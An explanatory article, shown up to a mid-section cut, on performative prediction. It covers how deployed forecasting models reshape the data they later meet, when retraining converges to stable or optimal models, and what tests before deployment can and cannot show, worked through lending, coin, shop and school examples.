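# Performative prediction: AI systems that change the data they later face

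## What does it mean for a system to change the data it later faces?

Performative prediction is prediction that influences the outcome or the data it is about. The term also names the branch of machine learning that studies how to learn under that influence. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing it. For example, saying "I apologize" is itself an apology. Forecasts about people often both describe behavior and change it, as when drivers change route after reading a traffic forecast or traders buy after reading a price forecast. Machine learning had little theory of this before 2020, because its standard framework assumes a fixed source of data that no model can affect.

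The standard example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field when its first version appeared in 2020. A bank uses records of past loans to build a model, a rule that takes facts about an applicant (the features, such as income and payment history) and returns a forecast, here the probability that the applicant will default. Deployment is when the bank starts to use the model on real applicants. An applicant with a high predicted probability of default gets a high interest rate, which makes the repayments larger and default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call this a simplified example to show the mechanism, and they did not measure the size of the effect at a real bank.

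Suppose a group of similar applicants all used to pay the ordinary rate, and 10 in 100 of them defaulted. A model built on those records forecasts a 10% risk of default for each applicant. If the bank then adds a surcharge that grows with the forecast, and each percentage point of forecast risk adds half a point to the default rate, the default rate rises to 15%.

The distribution has changed. This is the mix of cases a system meets, including how often each occurs and with what outcome. Engineers grade a model by its loss, a penalty for each wrong forecast. A common choice is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. The bank's model has an average loss of 0.09 on the old records and 0.13 on the loans it helps to set. Nobody made a mistake in the test, and the model fitted the old records as well as any single forecast could.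 The question for the theory, and for the evidence from policing, recommendation, medicine and language models, is how much anyone can learn about a system's behaviour after deployment from a test it passed before.

A recession would also have raised defaults. Distribution shift is any change in the mix of cases between the data behind a model and the data it meets later. The shift can be external, meaning it would have happened without the system, or self-induced, meaning the system's own deployment caused it (some papers call this endogenous or auto-induced). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example in which an ageing population changes the patients from outside, while a triage model may change who turns up and when. A bank that sees defaults rise from 10% to 15% can't tell from its ledger how much of the rise came from each kind of shift. To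 separate them, it would need a comparison group, such as similar borrowers whose interest rates the model didn't influence.

### Five routes from deployment to data

Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works on the subject and sorted the feedback loops in them using an earlier classification by Pagan and colleagues. With slight regrouping, these loops follow five routes.

- Deployment changes outcomes. The surcharge that causes defaults is the plain case.
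- People alter their features to get a better result. Loan applicants change their payment patterns once they suspect that the bank's model rewards it. In another of Kehrenberg and colleagues' examples, a family buys books after finding out that a model of student success counts the books in the home.
- The system records only what it looked at. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it made the loan, so its next batch of data contains approved applicants and nobody else. (Crime records that follow police patrols raise the same problem.)
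- Some people leave and others arrive. If a group keeps getting bad offers, its members apply elsewhere and their share of the data shrinks, in the extreme case to nothing.
- The system's outputs become later training data. Someone posts text that a language model wrote, and a developer collects it from the web to train the next model.

These routes can all operate at once, and they affect a prediction rule in different ways. If only the mix of applicants changes (covariate shift), and each type of applicant behaves as before, a rule that was right about each type stays right. Its average loss may still rise if the types it predicts poorly become more common. If the link between features and outcome changes (concept shift), the rule itself becomes wrong. The surcharge causes concept shift, though Kehrenberg and colleagues see a possible fix in predicting default for a given interest rate,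 which makes the rate one of the inputs. They think strategic behavior by applicants is harder to correct for, because the correlations in the historical records break down once people start to target them.

The selective record causes a different problem. Even if the world has not changed, the bank cannot discover which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid, however carefully it checks its forecasts against its own records.

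### Frozen and retrained models

If the bank freezes the model, its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its forecasts, stay the same. In the invented example, the frozen model keeps forecasting 10% while 15% default, and the error lasts as long as the bank uses the model. If the bank retrains the model, it gets new parameters from the newer data. Retraining is the usual response to distribution shift, whatever its cause, and Perdomo and colleagues say practitioners tend to see it as a tiresome chase after a moving target.

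Here is the chase, with the same invented numbers. Each version takes its forecast from the default rate that the version before it produced.

| Version of the model | Forecast | Defaults that follow | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 15% | 0.130 |
| Retrained once | 15% | 17.5% | 0.145 |
| Retrained twice | 17.5% | 18.75% | 0.153 |
| Limit of further retraining | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |

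The forecasts gradually become calibrated, which means that among people given a forecast of 20%, about 20% default. But the loss rises, because the surcharges have doubled the default rate and made individual outcomes harder to predict. A bank that monitored only the match between forecasts and defaults would see steady improvement. Different numbers could give a different pattern, and retraining may not converge.

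Such loops occur in practice. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026), an essay that draws on fifteen years of government projects, describes a Mexican social-services system whose interventions change the households it later scores. It also describes a model that predicts which HIV patients will drop out of care. Clinics contact the patients the model flags, and that outreach becomes part of the histories used to train the next model. The essay describes the structure of these loops but does not measure how much the data changed.

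When testers evaluate a frozen model, they are testing the same model that will stay in use, even if the world around it changes. If the system is retrained, their test covers only the first version, and later versions learn from data that did not exist at the time of the test.

### Predictions that confirm or defeat themselves

A self-fulfilling prediction makes its own outcome more likely, and a self-negating prediction makes it less likely. The bank's high score is self-fulfilling. Navigation software often makes self-negating predictions. For example, it forecasts that a side road will be quick, so drivers leaving a concert all take it and the road jams. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) links the difference to how people respond to one another. Expectations tend to confirm themselves when people do what they expect others to do, as in a bank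 run, and to defeat themselves when people do the opposite, as when drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy.

A self-fulfilling forecast can still be inaccurate. The bank's first forecast pushed defaults upwards, but its 10% was still below the actual 15%. Self-negation can also be the purpose of a forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite school districts in the United States that forecast each student's chance of graduating so they can help those whose chance is low. When the help works, more of these students graduate than forecast, which is the districts' aim.

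Palacio-Vera points out that judging a theory by its forecasts can mislead, because people who act on a forecast can make a false theory look right or a correct one look wrong.

### Can a public forecast come true?

Economists argued about this long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, claimed that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that a forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome being forecast. Morgenstern illustrated the difficulty with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to ride to Dover, Moriarty will wait for him there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can foresee that too, and the reasoning can continue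 indefinitely.

Two replies appeared in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied market prices, while Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may move voters towards the leader (the bandwagon effect) or towards the trailing candidate (the underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because nobody hears them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can still come true even though people react to it.

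In Simon's argument, p is the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, from 0 to 1, and R(p) is the share the candidate gets after voters have read the forecast. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. The argument assumes that R is continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The difference R(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, since no vote share is below 0, and it cannot be positive at p = 1, since no share is above 1. A continuous quantity that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere, and at that value of p the published forecast is correct.

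The same thing can be shown on a square graph, with forecasts along the bottom, results up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal. The bank's curve touches it at 20%, which is where retraining was heading.

So Morgenstern's claim was too strong, because reactions to a forecast do not by themselves rule out a correct one. But the proof shows only that a correct forecast exists, not how to find it. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far the public will believe the announcement, and may never know it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

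The other weak point is the assumption of continuity. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some critics think continuous reactions are so unlike real social behaviour that the 1954 result rarely applies. The worry seems well founded for automated decisions, which often depend on a cut-off. Suppose a school gives a tutor to every student whose forecast risk of dropping out exceeds 20%, and that in one group of similar students, 30% drop out without a tutor and 15% with one. Any forecast above 20% for this group brings in the tutor and lowers the dropout rate to 15%, while any other forecast leaves it at 30%. No forecast can come true, because the dropout rate falls abruptly at the cut-off without ever equalling the forecast. A model retrained each year would alternate between forecasts of 30% and 15%.

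Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a method that needs neither continuity nor advance knowledge of R, for cases where predictions change outcomes but not features. The method takes an algorithm that corrects its forecasts round by round as outcomes come in, and converts the results into a single predictor that can randomise. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

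The school example shows why randomising helps. Suppose two-thirds of the students, chosen at random, get a forecast just above 20% and the rest get one just below. The first group then drops out at a rate of 15% and the rest at 30%, which averages to 20%, as forecast. But comparing the two groups would show that both forecasts were off. Perdomo's guarantee therefore holds only for a chosen collection of checks, and a richer collection is harder to satisfy.

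He also proved that a forecast can match the outcomes it produces, on every check in a very broad class, and still explain none of the variation in them. Suppose, as an extreme case, that people follow the forecast completely, so that whatever probability the forecaster announces becomes the true one. Announcing 50% is then perfectly calibrated but no better than a coin toss for any individual, with an average squared loss of 0.25. Announcing 100% would have been just as well calibrated, with a loss of zero. Agreement between forecast and outcome, which both sides wanted in the older debate, is therefore a weak test when the forecaster influences the outcome.

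The problem is also harder in machine learning than it was for the economists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the 1954 papers dealt with one central forecast of one aggregate number. A deployed model makes a separate prediction for each person, and those people may change their features as well as their outcomes. The model may also be too simple to predict everyone correctly, even if nobody reacted. A curve from one number to another cannot represent all this, so the modern theory replaces it with a distribution map, a function that takes a model and returns the data distribution that results from deploying it.

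## How is the effect modelled, and when does retraining settle?

The core of the framework that Perdomo and colleagues proposed is the distribution map. It takes a model's parameters, θ, and gives D(θ), the mix of cases, features and outcomes together, that results from deploying that model. In the bank example, θ is the forecast and D(θ) is the mix of repayments and defaults once the surcharge is in place. Ordinary machine learning is the special case where D(θ) is the same for every θ.

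The framework simplifies heavily by assuming that the map from models to data never changes, so deploying the same model in March and in October must produce the same data. This excludes outside changes, such as a recession, and delayed reactions, such as people taking a year to notice a new rule. Later papers relax both restrictions, but the basic results are easier to follow with them in place.

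A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], for z ~ D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss, z is a random case from D(θ), and E means the average. The symbol θ appears twice because the model both makes the forecasts and helps produce the data. Tested risk is the model's average loss on data from before deployment. The feedback gap is performative risk minus tested risk, so a positive gap means the model does worse in use than in testing.

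Perdomo and colleagues then define two kinds of model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models, when each is scored on the data it would produce. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data it produced itself, when every other model is scored on those same data, so retraining on them returns the same model.

### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Each toss comes with a feature X, equal to +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, so θ sets how far each forecast is from 50%. The true probability of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the bias that would exist without any forecast and ε is the strength of the feedback. A positive ε makes the forecasts self-fulfilling, and a negative ε makes them self-negating.

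With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, before anyone uses a forecast (θ = 0), coins with X = +1 land heads 70% of the time and coins with X = −1 land heads 30% of the time. Ordinary learning on those records gives θ = 0.2. Deploying that model adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the bias, so the two groups now land heads 74% and 26% of the time. Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.24, the next round gives 0.248, and the sequence converges to 0.25. Retraining settles there because a model with θ = 0.25 forecasts a 75% chance of heads for coins with X = +1, and those coins then land heads 75% of the time. In general, the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε).

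The optimal model is different. With squared loss, the coin's performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333 with these numbers. That model forecasts 83.3% for a group in which 76.7% of tosses land heads, so it is overconfident. It still has the lowest loss, because bolder forecasts push the coins further from 50:50 and make them easier to predict. Up to this point, the gain from more predictable coins outweighs the cost of the error.

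On data from before deployment, the same model would have a tested risk of 1/4 − 2μθ + θ². Subtracting this from the model's risk after deployment gives a feedback gap of −2εθ².

| Model | θ | Forecast for X = +1 | Heads after deployment | Tested risk | Performative risk | Feedback gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.210 | 0.194 | −0.016 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.2125 | 0.1875 | −0.025 |
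| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.228 | 0.183 | −0.044 |

The two risk columns rank the three models in opposite orders. An institution that chose the model with the lowest risk in the test would deploy the one with the highest risk in use, even though all three have lower risk in use than in the test.

With ε = −0.2, the model θ = 0.2 still has a tested risk of 0.210, but its performative risk is higher, at 0.226. Whether the performative risk is above or below the tested risk depends only on the sign of ε. The records from before deployment are identical in both cases, so an engineer cannot use them to predict which will occur.

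### When retraining converges

Retraining reached the stable coin model within a few rounds. To prove when retraining settles in general, Perdomo and colleagues needed a limit on how far the data can move when the model changes. They measure this movement with the earth mover's distance, which treats each distribution as piles of earth, with higher piles for more common cases. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. If 2 in every 100 coins change from tails (0) to heads (1), the distance is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02.

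A distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models θ and θ′,

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

In the coin example with ε = 0.2, raising θ by 0.1 shifts the chance of heads by 2 percentage points in each group, a distance of 0.02. Dividing 0.02 by 0.1 gives a sensitivity of 0.2, which equals the coin's ε.

The theorem uses two more constants, γ and β, which describe the loss. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that its graph against the model's parameters curves upwards everywhere by at least a positive amount γ, like a bowl with no flat stretches. It must also be smooth, which means that the slope of this graph changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or in a data point. If ε < γ/β, then exactly one stable model exists and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

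The proof tracks two different models through one round of retraining. Suppose their parameters are a distance r apart.

1. By the definition of sensitivity, the data they produce are at most εr apart.
2. The slopes of the two average losses therefore differ by at most βεr at any point.
3. A bowl with curvature of at least γ can shift its lowest point by at most βεr/γ in response.

So after one round the two retrained models are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point, by Banach's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about maps that shrink distances. For the coin, γ and β are both 2, so the factor is 0.2, and the model's distance from 0.25 falls to a fifth each round, from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and then 0.002.

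This goes further than the 1954 fixed-point argument, which proved that a correct public forecast exists but didn't show how to reach it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also note that the theorem holds even if none of the available models describes the world correctly.

The theorem depends on all of its assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Deploying θ = 1 makes the outcome 0, so retraining gives θ = 0, which makes the outcome 1 and sends retraining back to θ = 1. Retraining alternates between these two models forever, with a squared loss of 1 in every round. No stable model exists, and the optimal model is θ = 1/2, with a loss of 1/4. The outcome jumps at the cut-off, so no finite ε can bound how fast the data change with θ, as with the school that gives tutors to students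 above a risk threshold.

Even a very small response of the data to the model can prevent retraining from converging if the loss has no curvature. "Performative Prediction" gives an example in which the loss is proportional to y × θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ produces the outcome y = εθ. If the outcome is slightly positive, the best model on the new data is −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome slightly negative, so the best model becomes +1. Retraining keeps switching the model between −1 and +1, whether ε is 0.001 or 1.

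Adding a penalty on large parameters gives the loss more curvature, which can be enough for the theorem to apply, but the model then fits the data less closely. Perdomo and colleagues also adapt the theorem to finite samples. Their version requires ε < γ/(2β), and the number of cases needed in each round grows exponentially with the number of quantities recorded per case. With ten features and an outcome, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of cases needed by 2¹¹, or about 2,000. This growth may be due more to the proof than to retraining itself, and later work greatly reduced the number needed.

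The theorem also assumes that the institution observes all of D(θ). In lending, one of the main applications that motivated the theorem, the lender sees repayments only from the applicants it accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted cases can misdirect the updates and undermine the guarantee of convergence.

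### Applicants who adjust their features

Before 2020, researchers had studied the route in which people alter their features, one of the five, in detail under the name of strategic classification. The institution deploys a classifier, and then each person responds to it. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game, and the institution's best move is the performatively optimal model. The convergence theorem gave strategic classification its first conditions under which ordinary retraining works despite strategic behaviour.

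To test this, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using credit records from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. They used ten features for each of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. Simulated applicants could change three of the features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real-estate loans they held. They could not change the others, such as age.

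Each applicant wants a low predicted probability of default, but faces a penalty that grows with the square of any change they make. If θ is the model's weight on a feature x, the applicant's best choice is to move the feature to x − εθ. People therefore shift a feature further when the model puts more weight on it or when it is easier to change (a larger ε). Their actual outcomes stay the same. For example, closing a credit line improves someone's score, but the simulation assumes it doesn't affect whether they repay.

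Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small but did not settle when ε was large. In a two-feature version, simple enough to plot the whole risk surface, small ε led to a stable model close to the optimal one, while large ε made the model swing back and forth.

By Perdomo and colleagues' own calculation, the theorem covers only one of the values of ε that they tested, 0.01. They also tried a procedure that takes one small step towards a lower loss in each round. Like full retraining, this converged for the small values of ε, although none of them met the stricter condition in the theorem for this procedure. So ε < γ/β is enough for convergence, but a system that doesn't meet this condition may still settle.

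The experiment tests the mathematics but provides little evidence about how real borrowers behave. It started from real records, then used an assumed formula to simulate how borrowers responded to the model. Estimating ε for a real population would require deploying different models and measuring what people did.

### Why a stable model can still be poor

A lender whose retraining has converged might take that as a sign of success. Perdomo and colleagues give some support for this view, with a limit on how far apart the stable and optimal models can be:

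distance between stable and optimal models ≤ 2Lε/γ

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a data point. When feedback is weak and the loss curves strongly, the two models are close together. For the coin the limit is 0.4 and the true distance is 0.083, so it is correct but loose.

When feedback is stronger, the limit can be too wide to be informative. In an invented example, a shop decides each season how much to stock, θ, between 0 and 1. Holding the stock costs θ²/2 and selling it brings in yθ, where y is the strength of demand, so the loss is θ²/2 − yθ. After each season the manager works out from the demand what stock would have been best, which is θ = y. But a fuller shop attracts more customers, so demand is always 0.75θ.

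When the shop is fully stocked, demand is 0.75, so the manager next orders 0.75. Demand then falls to 0.5625, the manager cuts the next order to match, and the stock gradually shrinks towards zero. This retraining meets every condition of the theorem, with γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75, and it converges at the predicted rate to the worst choice available, an empty shop that earns nothing. Keeping full stock would have earned 0.25 every season. The limit on the distance is 1.5 here, which is wider than the whole range of choices.

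The records never show that anything is wrong, because each order was the right response to last season's demand. Once the shop is empty there is no demand, so stocking nothing looks correct. The coin example has a milder version of the same problem. On fresh data collected while the stable model is deployed, the optimal model has a loss of 0.194 and the stable model has a loss of 0.1875, so an engineer comparing them would keep the stable one. The optimal model would reach its loss of 0.183 only after it was deployed. Perdomo and colleagues define a stable model as one that minimises loss on the data its own deployment produces, so no other model can have a lower loss on that data.

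Other cases resemble the shop example. Perdomo and colleagues proved that performative risk can be concave, shaped like an upturned bowl, even when ε < γ/β. In later papers, Miller and colleagues, and separately Perdomo, constructed cases in which stable models have the highest possible performative risk.

The optimal model can also be undesirable. In the bank example, retraining settles at a forecast of 20%, with a loss of 0.16. The bank gets the lowest loss, 0.10, by forecasting 0% for everyone, which removes the surcharge and keeps defaults at 10%. Borrowers would welcome that, but the forecast is false because 10% still default. In the coin example, the optimal model also gives false forecasts, and it lowers its loss by making the outcomes more extreme. Whether either model is desirable depends on how the outcomes affect people, which the loss doesn't measure.

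### Memory and outside change

The fixed map assumes that a population responds fully and at once to the latest model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the response depend on the population's current state as well. In their model the data in each round are a blend:

new data = (1 − α) × previous data + α × D(θ)

If α is 1, this is the original framework. If α is small, most of the population still reflects earlier models.

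Suppose α is 0.25 in the coin example. When the first model, θ = 0.2, goes into use, heads come up 71% of the time instead of 74%, because only a quarter of the eventual effect has occurred. Retraining after every round gives 0.2, 0.21, 0.218, 0.224, and so on, moving towards the same stable value of 0.25 but much more slowly. Anyone who checks a new system soon after launch would therefore measure a feedback gap well below the eventual one.

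Brown and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for retraining and a lazier variant to reach an equilibrium in this setting. They also show that the equilibrium is near an optimal classifier. They still assume a limit on how sharply the population responds. Their model also covers groups that respond at different speeds because some have better information or more resources. Early data from such a population would mostly show how the fastest group reacts.

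In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) extend the framework to include outside changes. They treat the data in each round as a mixture of D(θ), which responds to the model, and an external distribution that changes over time independently of the model. The stable model then changes from round to round, so retraining can at best follow it. Lee and Zrnic measure success by regret, the total extra loss compared with deploying each round's stable model.

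External data dilute the feedback, which makes the condition for successful retraining easier to meet. If they always make up at least half of the mixture, the theorem allows twice the sensitivity. But changes in the external data also move the stable model, and regret grows with the total distance it moves, so retraining on the latest data does badly when the outside world changes fast and unpredictably.

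Lee and Zrnic tested this in a credit-scoring simulation based on records of 30,000 people, again using a formula for how applicants adjust their features. When the external part moved to a new random position each round, regret was lowest if its share of the data shrank quickly. When the external part stayed fixed, the order reversed, and regret was lowest if all the data came from outside. To judge whether retraining will work, a bank therefore needs to know both how large the external share is and how steady the external part is.

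They also study how to search for the optimal model, which retraining alone cannot do. In one method, the institution splits the population in half, deploys slightly different models to the two halves and adjusts its model in the direction that gave the lower loss. The comparison includes each model's effect on its own half, which is missing from the shop's records. The method relies on the strong assumption that the performative risk is bowl-shaped, and it requires the institution to treat people differently for the sake of the experiment.

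### Dropping the limit on how people respond

All of these convergence results restrict the distribution map, and real decisions often break the restriction. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools in Wisconsin, where a student's chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off below which schools step in. When feedback is strong but continuous, a stable model may exist, but Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding it is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

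Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the institution choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. Their theorem, first posted in February 2026, makes no assumption about how people respond. It uses a no-regret algorithm, which updates a model each round so that its average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. (Lee and Zrnic's benchmark, by contrast, changes.) If an institution runs such an algorithm for T rounds and then picks one of the T resulting models at random for each use, the mixture is stable to within the algorithm's regret divided by T.

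The proof uses the fact that a no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who chooses each round's loss after seeing the current model. A population that reacts to the model is no harder to handle than such an opponent, so the guarantee applies there too. The proof must also account for differences between the cases observed and the average case under each model, but these average out to zero.

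Retraining on all the data so far, instead of only the latest batch, fixes the example that alternated between 1 and 0. Starting from 0, the next models are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and they approach 1/2. No single model is stable, since deploying 1/2 would produce only zeros. But the mixture of these models is nearly stable, and its loss approaches the optimal 1/4.

The same argument works when several firms' models affect the same people, as with competing navigation apps. An earlier result by Narang and colleagues required the firms' combined influence to be small. If each firm had a ratio εβ/γ of 0.2, that condition would fail once there were 25 firms. The new theorem has no such limit and also covers data that depend on the whole history of deployed models.

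Farina and Perdomo's conclusion that common learning methods naturally prevent runaway feedback loops holds only in a narrow sense. Their definition of stability compares the mixture with other models on data that the mixture has already produced, not on the data those other models would have produced. If the shop's manager averaged over all past seasons, the shop would still empty, just more slowly. Farina and Perdomo name the link between stability and optimality as an important open question.

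Reaching stability this way can also take many deployments, and each one may be expensive. A large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (September 2026), Farina and Perdomo reduced the number of deployments to roughly d × log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters and τ is the permitted error. Ignoring constants, a credit model with 17 parameters and a permitted error of 0.01 would need about 80 deployments, compared with about 10,000 for the general version of the earlier method.

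In the new method, the institution keeps a region of candidate models, deploys one of them and measures the average slope of the loss on the data that come back. It uses the slope to decide which part of the region to discard. After enough rounds, it can calculate the right mixture of the models already tried without deploying any more. Farina and Perdomo also prove that when the permitted error is small, no method can do much better against the worst possible distribution map. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the institution doesn't need to randomise, because averaging the parameters of the mixture gives a single stable model.

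In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), Hardt assumes that the distribution map has a part that responds to the deployed model and a part that doesn't. According to Farina and Perdomo's summary, repeated retraining then converges to stable signals in the data.

The deployment-saving method assumes a convex loss, which can have flat stretches but no separate dips. Without convexity, even an approximately stable mixture may not exist. Farina and Perdomo give a simple example in which every possible mixture misses stability by at least 1/4. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so the method's guarantee doesn't cover them. An earlier paper by Mofakhami and colleagues proves convergence for neural networks, but only by again limiting how strongly the data may respond to the model.

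## What can a test before deployment show, and what can it not?

When a bank decides whether to use a new model, it can test the model on last year's loans, but no one has reacted to the model yet. Some test results will still hold once the model sets interest rates, and others may not. Which results hold depends largely on whether they concern particular applicants or the whole mix of applicants, and on whether the bank keeps the model unchanged.

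### Inputs, responses and rates

How often a system does something depends on how it responds to each input and on how often each input arrives:

rate of a behaviour = sum over all inputs x of P(behaviour given x) × P(x)

Deployment cannot change how a frozen model responds to a given input, because its parameters stay the same, but it can change P(x), the frequency of each input x.

Suppose a lender's model turns down 2% of applicants with long credit histories and 30% of those with short ones. In the test data, 10% of applicants have short histories, so the model turns down 4.8% overall. After deployment, the lender's quick automated decisions attract people whom slower lenders refuse, and the share with short histories rises to 40%. The model now turns down 13.2% of applicants, although it treats each of them as it would have in the test. If the lender retrains the model on the newer records,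 its decisions about the same applicants may also change.

| | Long history, turned down | Short history, turned down | Share with short history | Turned down overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the test | 2% | 30% | 10% | 4.8% |
| Frozen model in use | 2% | 30% | 40% | 13.2% |
| Retrained model in use | 1% | 40% | 40% | 16.6% |

Findings about particular inputs therefore remain true as long as the model stays frozen. If a tester shows that the model rejects an application but accepts the same one with a different postcode, that result still holds whoever applies later. The test also shows that the overall rate must stay between 2% and 30% for any mix of the two groups. These limits assume that each group is uniform, but "short history" covers many kinds of applicant, and the mix within the group can change too.

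Testers also learn nothing about inputs they never tried. A random test of 10,000 cases has only about a 1% chance of including an input that occurs once in a million. Deployment can make such an input common, because applicants who find something that gets a loan approved will tell others.

All of this holds only if the whole system is frozen. If a frozen model's input includes a customer profile that the bank keeps updating, the same customer may get a different answer next month.

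A model's accuracy is more likely to change after deployment than its behaviour, because whether a forecast is right depends on what happens after it is made. The bank's loss rose after deployment even though its frozen model never changed a forecast.

### How large can the feedback gap be?

The quantities from the convergence theory also bound the feedback gap. Let φ be the model in use when the bank gathered its test data, and let θ be the new model. The test measures θ's loss on D(φ), but after deployment θ's data come from D(θ).

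1. L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a data point. If a small part of the data moves a distance r, the loss on that part changes by at most L × r.
2. Adding up all the parts, the average loss changes by at most L times the earth mover's distance between D(φ) and D(θ).
3. By the definition of sensitivity, that distance is at most ε times the distance between the two models.

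So the feedback gap, in either direction, is at most

L × ε × distance between θ and φ

In the bank example, a forecast of 10% has a loss of 0.81 if the borrower defaults and 0.01 otherwise, so L is the difference, 0.8. Each point of forecast risk adds half a point to the default rate, so ε is 0.5. The old records come from a time without surcharges, which is equivalent to a forecast of zero, so the distance between the models is 0.1. Multiplying the three gives 0.04, which equals the rise in loss from 0.09 to 0.13.

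Now suppose the bank has been using the 10% forecast for a while and wants to change it to 10.4%. If it tests the revision on data from the current model, the feedback gap is at most about 0.0016. Borrowers are as sensitive as before, but the two models are so close that the switch can hardly change the data. Tests on recent data are therefore a much better guide to a small revision than to a first launch. But twenty-five such revisions would take the forecast from 10% to 20%, and by then the test of the first version would be useless.

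An old test is good enough if the model passed it by more than this limit. To choose between two models, the bank needs one to lead by more than the sum of their limits. The coin's ranking could reverse after deployment because the leads in the test were smaller than that. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Jagadeesan and colleagues use the same limit to search for a good model. They calculate it from the data of every model deployed so far and keep the tightest result, which lets them discard some bad models without deploying them.

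The limit applies to averages, so a gap of 0.01 over all borrowers could be a gap of 0.2 for one borrower in twenty and none for the rest. The bank also needs to know ε, and its old records may contain no information about ε.

### Old records fit any amount of feedback

Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, a preprint about forecasting in markets where algorithms trade, proved this with a very simple model. A trader uses the market's history H to forecast the next price change, Y, and then buys or sells an amount A. The outcome is

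Y = μ(H) + βA + noise

where μ(H) is the part that history predicts and β is the effect of each unit of trading on the price. The trader tests the forecast on records from before it had acted on any forecast, so A was always zero. The term βA then vanishes whatever β is, and every value of β fits the records equally well.

The loss after deployment depends on β. Suppose a forecaster has learned μ(H) perfectly and trades an amount equal to its forecast. If its forecasts have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, its average squared loss after deployment is 0.25 + β². With no feedback (β = 0), the loss is 0.25, the same as in the test. It is 0.5 if β is 0.5 or −0.5, and 1.25 if β is 1 or −1. A longer history would allow a more precise estimate of μ(H) but would not rule out any of these values of β.

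In this model, feedback in either direction makes a perfect forecaster worse. The coin example differed because its self-fulfilling forecasts made the tosses less random, whereas the noise in Schmitt's model stays the same size.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that even when a bank already uses a model, its records of how people reacted are often not enough to isolate the effect of the forecasts. If the model always gives the same forecast for the same features and varies smoothly with them, every applicant with a given low income and payment history has received the same forecast. The bank can't tell how much of their default rate comes from the low income and how much from the interest rate that the forecast produced.

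Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that a forecast's effect on the outcome can be recovered by treating the forecast as one more input, if the old forecasts were partly random, took only a few separate values, or varied in a more complicated way than the true relationship does. Cut-offs can stop retraining from settling, but they help with measurement because they produce only a few separate values. Two students with almost identical records may fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, and comparing such pairs can reveal the tutor's effect.

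### When the better forecaster becomes the worse one

Schmitt's next theorem is about how forecasters rank. Suppose the signal H has mean 0 and variance 1, and the price change before deployment is H plus noise. A bold forecaster predicts H, while a cautious one predicts c′H, where c′ is less than 1. The bold forecaster has the lower loss on historical data because its only error is the noise.

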